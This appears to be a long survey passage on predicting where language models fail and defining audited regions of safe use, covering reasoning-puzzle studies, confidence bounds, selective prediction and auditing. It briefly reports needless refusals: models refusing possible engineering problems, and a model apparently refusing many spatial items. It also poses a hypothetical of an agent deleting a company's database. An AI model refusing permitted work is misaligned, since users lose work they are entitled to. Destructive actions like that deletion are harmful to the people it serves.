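*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, July 2025) presents generators for tasks that people would find easy but tedious. In one task, the model counts how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph. The table shows, for four of the models tested, the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts.

| Words to count | Minimum paragraph length | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 3 27B |
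|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 150 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 65% |
| 6 | 50 | 100% | 75% | 95% | 45% |
| 6 | 150 | 95% | 30% | 35% | 5% |

Lengthening either the list or the paragraph alone had almost no effect on DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, but lengthening both lowered it sharply. A linear logistic test model would need an interaction term to describe this. The threshold account explains it more simply, since the work is roughly the length of the list times the length of the paragraph. Each figure is based on only 20 problems, so the small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI's o1 eventually failed too, scoring below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs of length 2,000 or more.

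The other tasks involved logical formulas, arithmetic word problems and travel plans, and in most cases models got worse as the tasks grew. In some failures, small errors added up, and in others the model missed a fact in a long text. Models also guessed instead of working out the answer. On the logic questions, they looked for quick ways to rule out options, which worked only when the formulas were small. Longer tasks can therefore lead a model to switch to a worse method, as well as giving it more chances to make errors.

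### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known experiments of this kind are in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides through a single gap, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In the fourth puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

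In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Around the same point, the models began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

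A sudden collapse in accuracy is weak evidence for such a barrier. If a model made each move correctly with probability 0.995, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with 6 disks, 53% with 7, 28% with 8 and 8% with 9. The fall is steep only because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Critics also objected to the experiment's design. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that models had too few tokens to write out the answers to the largest puzzles. By its corrected estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk puzzle needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk puzzle about 82,000, while Apple's limit was 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because no more than five pairs can cross with a boat that holds three.

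Apple's revised paper leaves out the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The objections don't explain the failures that remain. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, when the model had used little of its available output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average at both sizes. Something other than the number of moves must affect difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, but they did not test this.

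### Newer models and single hard steps

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine puzzles and newer models. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro now maintained their performance on River Crossing at every difficulty level, but every model still failed the hardest problems about measuring water with two jugs. The best model varied by puzzle. GPT-5 Pro did far better than the others on logical satisfiability, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most scrambled Rubik's Cube.

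Utsho and colleagues take the sharp drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts because they assume genuine reasoning would decline gradually. But their own formula for the success rate, per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps, also predicts a sharp drop. They also did not give models more tokens for harder puzzles, so some failures may again come from running out of tokens.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) separated the possible causes better by putting the solution strategy in the prompt and asking for one move at a time, showing the model only the current position. The model therefore had no long text to search and no earlier mistakes to copy. In the Tower of Hanoi, mistakes were uncommon at every step. In Checker Jumping, models almost always got most moves right but got a few wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves varied by model.

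Because of these hard moves, a longer puzzle can be easier than a shorter one. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping when it chose each move by a vote among repeated answers.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% |

A designer who predicted difficulty from the number of checkers would have got this order badly wrong.

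Average accuracy per move would be just as misleading. Suppose a model makes 254 moves correctly with probability 0.9999 and one move with probability 0.1. It solves the whole puzzle about 10% of the time, but its average accuracy would predict 40%. Voting lowers the success rate further, because the majority nearly always picks the wrong move at the hard step. Pushkin and Abbé had the models plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, so it was capable of making the hard moves.

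None of these experiments let models use tools. According to Pushkin and Abbé, critics of the Apple study found that the same models could write a short program that printed the whole solution. A program that works for 8 disks also works for 20, so the number of disks would hardly affect difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban by comparing it to a mathematics exam that makes students integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable for studying unaided reasoning, but a test that allows code would better predict the failures of a system that can run it.

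### Complexity beyond the number of steps

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems in which arguments conflict and the model has to work out which claims survive, or change the arguments to get a required result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 57.5% of the problems in the first five of 15 levels and 35.0% in the last five. Later levels add longer chains of reasoning, more counterarguments and more distractions, often together, so the decline can't be attributed to any one of them.

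The generator did vary one feature evenly across all tasks and levels, which was the rule for deciding which of two arguments is stronger. Qwen3.8-27B solved 51.1% of the problems when the rule compared only the last uncertain step of each argument, and 27.2% when it compared the weakest part of each argument. The second rule makes the solver examine more of the argument, so the difference may be another effect of the amount of work. The difference is still large, and a designer could easily overlook the choice of rule.

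### Familiar wording and likely answers

Language models learn by predicting text, which suggests a source of difficulty that theories of human reasoning wouldn't include. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) found that a model's accuracy depends heavily on how likely the task, the input and the answer are to appear in its training data. For example, reversing a list of words takes the same procedure whether the result is an ordinary sentence or a jumble, but a model that has learned to produce likely text should do better when the result is an ordinary sentence. ADeLe's atypicality rating covers part of this, since it measures how unusual an item is.

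Malek and colleagues tested how familiarity affects models, including the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing a few words or numbers in each. One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the solver must decide whether all of them can become the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

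Models did well on the famous puzzles but poorly on the trivial versions, often repeating steps from the solution to the original. To test whether the models failed because they didn't understand the easy problem, Malek and colleagues rewrote the trivial puzzles in a different setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who change teams, with 31 fans of one team, 31 of another and 49 of a third. Every model did better on these than on the trivial puzzles that kept the famous wording.

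This is strong evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle causes failures, because the logic stays the same while the wording changes. A theory of how people solve the puzzle would rate the trivial version as much easier, but it was harder for these models. A person who had memorised the original might make the same mistake, but few people have memorised as many puzzles as a language model has.

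Familiarity cannot fully explain why models fail. In their Tower of Hanoi test, Raju and Netrapalli numbered the disks in a random order, so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave models the algorithm. Accuracy still fell with length, following the same formula as on other tasks.

### Fallacies predicted for people

A theory can predict which wrong answer people will give as well as how often they will fail. The erotetic theory of reasoning, developed by Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas, does this for problems in logic. ("Erotetic" means "to do with questions".) According to the theory, people treat a premise that offers alternatives as a question and the next premise as a clue to its answer. They keep the alternative that best matches the clue and may drop the others too soon. Here is one of its examples:

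Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60% of people say yes, but John could have a queen and someone else a jack, and Sally's king is unrelated to either alternative.

*Humans in Humans Out* (2023) tested early OpenAI models on 61 problems based on the theory. The share of answers that were humanlike fallacies rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) automated the method. Its program combines and alters simple logical premises, and keeps a problem only if the theory predicts a definite conclusion that is logically wrong. The program then puts the problem into an invented setting, such as an alchemist's notes on "cosmic dust" and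 "vital mercury", and the model has to say what, if anything, follows.

Thirty-eight models, the newest from early 2025, answered 383 of these problems. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, were no more accurate, but their errors were somewhat more likely to be the predicted fallacy (rank correlation 0.36).

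This suggests that the theory is better at predicting which mistake a strong model will make than whether it will make one. Every problem had a predicted fallacy, so there were no similar problems without one to test whether the fallacy added difficulty. The theory also supplied the "human" answers to the new problems, and people might not make exactly those mistakes.

Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, without changing the problem's logic or length. A solver who first reads that Sally has a king has no alternatives to discard yet, so the theory predicts fewer fallacies. The reversal turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into correct answers. The effect was statistically significant for most of the 38 models.

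The significance tests appear to exaggerate the order effect. The published figures for GPT-4.5 fit a comparison between the 25 fallacies in the original order and the 8 of those that did not become correct when the order changed. That comparison leaves out any new fallacies on the other 358 problems. Some of the 25 answers might also have changed if the model had been run again in the same order. An order effect is plausible, since people show one too, but a fair test would count all the fallacies in both orders.

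### Items that are easy for people and hard for models

To keep out bots, a website needs puzzles that people can solve and models can't. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) generates such puzzles, with tasks such as mentally rotating an object or picturing a scene from another viewpoint. It calculates difficulty as a weighted sum of item features, as in the linear logistic test model, but the weights come from people's response times in a pilot study rather than their error rates. It then uses these difficulty scores to sort items into easy, medium and hard.

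The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 31.0% of 1,050 items, while random guessing would have solved 21.4%. The paper's detailed results give a human score of 89.5% on a smaller set, but another table gives 99.8%. Claude Opus 4 scored 7.1%. Poor spatial reasoning alone would hardly put a model that far below guessing, so it probably refused many items or answered in the wrong format.

| Ability | People | o4-mini | Guessing |
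|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial perception | 96.7% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Orientation and perspective | 95.6% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Mental rotation | 89.6% | 31.6% | 16.7% |
| Several transformations in a row | 83.3% | 25.3% | 25.0% |

The order of difficulty of the four abilities was the same for people and o4-mini. With only four categories, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the same features may make spatial items harder for both, even though the model performs much worse overall. If so, weights fitted to human results might rank the items correctly for a model but greatly overestimate its chance of solving them.

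The formula helps keep the items easy for people but does not keep them hard for models, and developers could train models on the generator's output.

### Which features carry over, and for how long

The amount of work an item requires is the feature most likely to make it harder for both people and models. More rules make matrix problems harder for people, and models without tools fail more often on longer tasks. The order of premises probably also affects both. Resemblance to a famous puzzle and the probability of the answer affect language models much more than people. Spatial transformations slow people down but rarely make them fail, while models from 2025 did little better than guess on them.

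Even when a feature affects humans and models in the same direction, its weight must be estimated separately for each model. The same increase in word counting lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 60 percentage points and o1's by only 5. Checker Jumping shows that the weight may also change with puzzle size.

The weights for models can go out of date within a year. In June 2025, the reasoning models in Apple's study mostly failed River Crossing puzzles that took 11 moves. By April 2026, two newer models solved River Crossing reliably, although the two studies may not have used the same puzzle sizes. Training can change the weights even faster. Deveci and colleagues trained the small Qwen3.5-4B on problems from their own generator, and its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It improved even at levels it had not been trained on. A developer should re-estimate the weights on fresh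 items from the generator after every new model, round of training or change of tools.

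## Defining a region of safe use from predicted success

Predicting a model's failures is useful mainly because it helps people decide which tasks to give the model. A simple rule can make that decision. An evaluator describes each task by features that anyone can check before the model sees it, such as its length, subject or demand levels. The evaluator then admits the task only if tests have shown that the model rarely fails on tasks with those features:

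admit a task if L(its features) > 1 − limit

L is a lower confidence bound on the model's success rate for tasks with those features. The safe-use region is the set of tasks that the rule admits.

The limit is the highest failure rate the evaluator will accept, such as 1%. The confidence, often 95%, describes the testing procedure. At 95%, a set of tasks whose true failure rate exceeds the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. Coverage is the share of the tasks the model will be given in actual use that fall inside the region. A developer can satisfy almost any limit by shrinking the region, so a claim of safety means little without the coverage.

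Using a lower bound on the success rate instead of the best estimate makes the rule stricter when evidence is limited. Suppose a model solves 199 of 200 test tasks. The best estimate of its failure rate is 0.5%, but at 95% confidence the evaluator can conclude only that the rate is below about 2.4%. The rule would admit such tasks if the limit on failures were 5%, but not if it were 1%.

The rule does not specify which features to use. Difficulty for people is not enough on its own, because the 2024 study of 32 models found no range of easy items on which the models made no errors.

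### Judging a model and its assessor as a pair

A less accurate system can have a larger region of safe use if its failures are easier to predict. The table shows two invented systems whose failure rates the evaluator knows exactly.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | System A fails | System B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one rule | 50% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Short, several rules | 20% | 4% | 0.5% |
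| Long | 30% | 4% | 40% |
| All tasks | 100% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

Which system is better depends on the limit. With a limit of 1%, system A has no region of safe use, while system B can be used on every short task, a coverage of 70%. With a limit of 5%, system A can be used on every task, while system B's coverage is still 70%.

The *PredictaBoard* benchmark (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by scoring a model together with an assessor that predicts the model's chance of success on each question. The pair accepts only questions whose predicted chance of success is above some threshold. The pair's score is the largest share of questions it can accept while keeping the error rate among them within 5%, 10% or 20%. Scoring the assessor alone would reward pairing it with a model that always fails, since such a model is perfectly predictable.

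The researchers tested 41 models, most of them open-weight, on MMLU-Pro. They built assessors by combining four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three standard classifiers, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs. Most of the assessors were close to useless, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of the questions at a tolerance of 20%, far fewer at 10%, and almost none below 5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on, the regions were smaller and different pairs performed best.

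The pair that did best at the 20% tolerance used a version of GPT-4o, and Pacchiardi and colleagues examined its most surprising results. The failures that the assessor had rated least likely were on short questions, many of which looked straightforward. The unexpected successes were on very long questions, often about law or engineering. The researchers attribute the failures to the model and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. But an assessor that uses a general numerical summary of the text may also miss what makes a short question hard. Demand ratings did somewhat better in the ADeLe study, even on new benchmarks.

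We can infer little from these results about how large the regions would be for current models. The best model in the study solved 75% of MMLU-Pro. A model that solved 96% could accept every question at a tolerance of 5%, regardless of its assessor. The scores also don't meet the rule for a safe-use region, because they include no confidence bound. The benchmark finds the threshold that accepts the most test questions while meeting the tolerance, then reports coverage on those same questions, so the error rate on new questions could easily be higher.

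### How many tests a region needs

If an evaluator draws n tasks independently and at random from a region, a model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of solving them all. When p is 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 299 tasks can claim a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 tasks without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n tasks without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at the same confidence.

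Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of calculation to safety tests. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to support a limit of 1% on the rate of harm. But 520 clean results hardly help an evaluator decide whether harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, because they are 77% as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one.

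A region can easily fail the test even when its failure rate is below the limit. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. An evaluator can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then needs 473 tests to support the same 1% limit.

The calculation also requires the test tasks to resemble the tasks the model will be given. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy will be 94% on a test of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 86% if those numbers are reversed. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Engineers of self-driving vehicles call the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work its "operational design domain", and Wiesbrock proposes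 attaching probabilities to those conditions so that testers can sample them in the right proportions.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy are less certain because the benchmark is only a sample. A safe-use region is always a claim about the wider population, so it has this added uncertainty.

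An evaluator could avoid depending on the mix of tasks by requiring the limit to hold for each kind of task separately. If the system fails less than 1% of the time on every kind, it also fails less than 1% of the time on any mixture of them. But this takes many more tests. Five features with four levels each divide the tasks into 1,024 cells, and 299 tests in each cell come to 306,176. ADeLe's 18 scales, with six levels each, would produce about 100 trillion cells.

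Testing many cells also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 cells 299 times each and admits those without failures. If every cell had a true failure rate of just over 1%, about five would still be admitted. To keep the chance of admitting even one such cell below 5%, the evaluator needs 757 tests per cell, or 75,700 in all. If the evaluator instead admitted all 100 cells when no test failed and none otherwise, 299 tests per cell would be enough. But a region whose cells all failed 0.1% of the time, well within the limit, would almost certainly be rejected because of at least one failure in the 29,900 tests.

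Evaluators therefore have to pool cells or use a formula that predicts success in one cell from results in others. Both methods require fewer tests, but rely on the assumption that similar tasks have similar failure rates.

### When failures gather in one corner

That assumption can be badly wrong. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took templates for school word problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They gave the problems to three small models several times and scored the majority answer. For some templates, most of a model's failures involved a single value. In a problem about counting a juggler's blue golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In a recipe problem, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came when the ratio included one part water. The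 model wrongly converted the cup of water into teaspoons.

Suppose a model fails 0.5% of a template's problems, and 82% of those failures involve a value that appears in 5% of the problems. The model then fails 8.2% of the problems with that value and only about 0.09% of the others. The template as a whole meets a 1% limit on failures, but a user whose tasks involve that value would see about one failure in every twelve. An evaluator who knows about the value can exclude it, which reduces coverage by 5% and removes 82% of the failures.

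A theory of difficulty probably wouldn't identify such a value. Under most theories, the choice between 2/7 and 3/7 would be incidental, and both versions would get the same demand ratings. Kim and colleagues search for these values automatically. Their program tests a sample, finds which values the failures share, and tests more problems with those values. It then reweights the results to estimate the overall failure rate. For an equally precise estimate, random sampling usually needed between one and 17 times as many tests, and in one case 156 times as many. The search needs some failures to learn from, and it works less well when failures are spread out.

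The usual measures of an assessor can miss a small group of failures with high predicted success. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 tasks, and an assessor gives ten of the 100 failures the highest predicted success of all and the other 90 the lowest. Its AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that accepts a successful task also accepts those ten failures. The best threshold therefore leaves ten failures among 910 accepted tasks, or 1.1%, which is above a limit of 1%. Average calibration error can't guarantee that limit either. In the ADeLe study, the demand-based assessor had an average error of 0.04 on new benchmarks, four times a 1% limit.

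No choice of features can exclude failures that vary from one attempt to the next, because they are not concentrated in any particular group of items. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables of penguins, the models did well on some questions and badly on others. On questions about logical validity, they were more likely to change their answer to the same question between attempts. Better features could therefore enlarge the region of safe use more for the penguin problems than for the validity questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Developers can work around an agent's failures if they always occur on the same tasks, but not if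 they occur on different tasks from run to run.

### Selective prediction and conformal guarantees

A system can also decide for each question whether to answer it. Researchers call this selective prediction. They measure it by coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two ways of deciding when Qwen3-14B should answer trivia questions. They either asked the model whether its own answer was true and converted the response into a calibrated probability, or trained a separate version of the model to judge the answers. On TriviaQA questions, the trained judge raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the model itself to abstain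 did not consistently help.

The researchers then applied the same judge to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Under a scoring rule that rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, the system scored worse than if it had never answered. The calibration, based on 500 TriviaQA questions, did not transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

Conformal methods add a guarantee that holds for any model and any confidence score. In a simple version, the evaluator collects 999 tasks with known answers and finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the system would have given a wrong answer to at most nine. The chance that it gives a wrong answer to the next task is then at most (9 + 1)/1,000, or 1%. The proof assumes that the 999 tasks and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. That assumption would fail if, for example, users began to ask harder questions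 after the threshold was set.

As Terven and colleagues note, this guarantee covers all tasks, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 10% of tasks, a 1% chance of a wrong answer per task allows one in ten of its answers to be wrong. A person who sees only the answers would want a limit on selective risk. The evaluator can get one by fixing the threshold and then testing the system on fresh tasks that it accepts. This takes the same number of tests as for any other region.

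### Calibration across many subgroups

A conformal guarantee is also an average over tasks, so it can hold even when errors are frequent on some kinds of task. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring predicted probabilities to match observed success rates within each of many overlapping groups of tasks. A typical algorithm finds the group and predicted value with the largest error, resets the prediction for those tasks to their observed success rate, and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

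*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) shows why the choice of groups matters. It starts with a predictor already calibrated for each topic. On computer-security questions where the predictor gave Qwen3-8B a 70% to 80% chance of being right, the average prediction was 76% and the model got 75% right. But the model was right only 50% of the time when its written reasoning considered several plausible answers, and 91% of the time otherwise. Judging by the percentages, there were only 87 responses, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

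Adding reasoning-based groups to the topic groups reduced the predictor's squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. Calibration within topics stayed about as good.

The guarantee covers only the groups someone thought to include, and it is weaker for small ones. Fedorova and colleagues' definition divides the permitted error by the group's share of all tasks. If the permitted squared error is 0.001 for a group containing every task, it is 0.1 for a group containing 1% of them, which allows predictions to be wrong by about 30 percentage points. The method also needs labelled examples that represent the tasks the model will be given.

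### Features or the model's own confidence

Selective prediction often relies on the model's own confidence, while a safe-use region relies on features of the task. Confidence has the advantage of reflecting what happened on a particular attempt, including things that task features cannot show, such as the model's reasoning going back and forth between two answers.

Models are not very good at predicting their own success, however. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* draws on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which most agents could not tell the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its success. Checking whether repeated answers agree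 catches some errors, but it would miss the one in the problem about the juggler's golf balls, because the model kept getting the same fraction wrong.

In the 2025 paper, models' performance varied greatly between prediction tasks that used the same dataset. An evaluator who defines a region by broad features, such as subject, therefore cannot include a whole subject in the region of safe use after testing one task from it.

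*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) measures how improbable a model rates the words of a prompt and uses this to predict errors before the model writes anything. The method worked on five benchmarks, including ones about idioms and metaphors. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

None of these studies compares features and confidence on the same tasks at a limit as strict as 1%, so it remains unclear which would give the larger region. Features have the clear advantage that users can know beforehand which tasks the region includes. A hospital can read, for example, that it includes discharge summaries of up to two pages and excludes dose calculations, and can plan its work around that. With a confidence threshold, the hospital can't find out whether a document qualifies until it has submitted it. A system can also use both methods,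 rejecting tasks outside the region and abstaining on those inside it when its confidence is low, provided that the evaluator tests the combination.

### Reliability over many tasks

Even when failures are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of tasks, just as it grows with the number of steps in a long task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines reliability as the chance that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure. This chance depends on the mix of tasks the model will be given, called the operational profile.

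Their simplest formula starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After N tests without a failure, the chance that the next n tasks all succeed is:

(N + 1) / (N + n + 1)

After 299 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 100 tasks all succeed is 300/400, or 75%. The chance that the next 300 all succeed is 50%. An organisation that plans to run thousands of tasks should therefore expect some failures, even in a region that has passed its test.

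The full model divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data-science problems. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, so each subdomain needs fewer tests. The evaluator also supplies a range of starting assumptions, and the model produces a corresponding range of reliability estimates. A cautious evaluator can use the lower end. In a simulation with small samples and a known mix of tasks, the estimates were about as accurate as those of three simpler Bayesian methods, so the main benefit is seeing how much the estimates depend on the assumptions.

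Sharing results between subdomains can mislead when the subdomains differ. In the paper's results table, GPT-4o answers 91% of the questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on another in the same domain. With little data on the harder benchmark, sharing results would pull its estimated success rate towards that of the easier one and make it look safer than it is. If the harder benchmark's share of the work rose from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's overall success rate would fall from 87% to 59%. The 55% may be a mistake, because the paper's description of its graphs gives a different ranking of the models on the harder benchmark than the table does.

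The formulas also assume that each task begins in a new session, with no memory of earlier tasks. Agents that work for hours on connected tasks break this assumption, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such agents need a different model.

### Weighing failures by harm

So far every failure has counted the same, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat the severity of failures as a separate part of reliability, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power.

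Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its formatting tasks, at a cost of $10 per failure, and on 0.01% of its database tasks, at a cost of $100,000 per failure. The expected loss is 10 cents per formatting task and $10 per database task. If the evaluator set a single failure-rate limit of 0.1%, they would admit the database tasks and reject the formatting tasks, even though the formatting tasks have the lower expected loss.

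A better rule sets a separate limit for each level of harm. The evaluator might allow minor failures on 1% of tasks and severe ones on 0.001%. A task enters the region only if its predicted failure rates are within both limits. But showing that a rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 tests without a severe failure. Kaur calculates that if the feared rate of a harm is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without that harm would not halve the odds of the feared rate relative to a rate half as high.

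More selective tests can help. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a testing campaign elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single campaign that elicits no harm is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark on which a dangerous model produces harm 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. However, someone has to establish the 90% and 10% rates, which may be as hard as the original problem.

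A developer can also add a second safeguard, such as a program that checks each database command. Multiplying the two failure rates is justified only if the agent and the checker fail independently, and both may miss the same unusual command. If each had passed 1,000 tests, each would have a failure rate below about 0.3%, and the product would be 0.0009%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from 2020 that does not assume independence. It adds up the tests of the components that would all have to fail, which gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This is only half the bound for the agent alone and still 150 times the limit for severe failures. For tasks with that limit, removing the agent's permission to delete anything may be more practical than proving that it almost never will.

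## Auditing a region of safe use

A developer who claims a region of safe use usually chooses the tests that support it, so a hospital or regulator may want an outside auditor to check the claim. The auditor needs access to the exact system customers will use, tasks the developer has not seen, and a reliable way to grade the answers. The auditor also needs a sample of customers' real tasks to estimate how often they fall outside the region, which test items can't show.

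Suppose a developer says that its model wrongly approves or rejects fewer than 1% of single-currency supplier invoices of up to 20 lines. The auditor has to find out whether this is true without relying on the developer's own results.

### Fixing the claim before the test

The developer should publish the features, the failure limit and the definition of a failure before the auditor tests anything. Otherwise, if the model failed on long invoices, the developer could lower the maximum length from 20 lines to 17 and call the remaining results a pass. The developer would have used those results to choose the new maximum, so they would not be a fair test of it.

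*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sets out such a claim for an invented customer-support service. The claim covers a single conversation about a disputed bill, for a stated group of customers and one version of the service. Severe failures include materially wrong advice and disclosure of private account details. The service passes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5%. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the bound is 2.9%, so the service does not pass. If the rule had not been fixed in advance, the developer could have reported only the 1.8%.

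In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied whether 12 language models would reject engineering problems about physically impossible beams and disks. Before their follow-up experiments, they wrote down their predictions and the rules for judging the results. They reported that two of the predictions failed.

### Drawing fresh items

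The auditor then draws new tasks from the region, for example by running the developer's generator with a secret random seed. New tasks are needed because a fix can look better on old items than it is. One such fix had Claude Opus 5 label each answer separately instead of giving its whole reply a single label. With a clear rule for when to decline, it rejected 14 of Yang and Wang's 20 original impossible beams using separate labels, up from 10 using a single label. On 40 new impossible beams and disks, it rejected 20, up from 19.

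The items must also not give away their answers. In an earlier set of Yang and Wang's problems, the stated load or speed alone separated impossible designs from possible ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.94 to 1.00), so a model could have rejected the impossible ones without calculating anything. In the new set, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.57, close to guessing.

An auditor should also count needless refusals. Yang and Wang tested a prompt that awarded one point for a right answer and deducted nine for a wrong one. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and refused no possible ones. But the same prompt made Claude Haiku 5.5 refuse 16 of 20 possible beams, which an auditor who looked only at wrong answers might call an improvement.

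### Second raters and the edge of the region

A program can count the lines on an invoice, but a rater has to judge a feature such as "requires little planning". In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate almost 20,000 benchmark items for 18 capabilities. They dropped two of the capabilities, including prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the two models' ratings were almost unrelated. For each of the other 16, the models' ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items.

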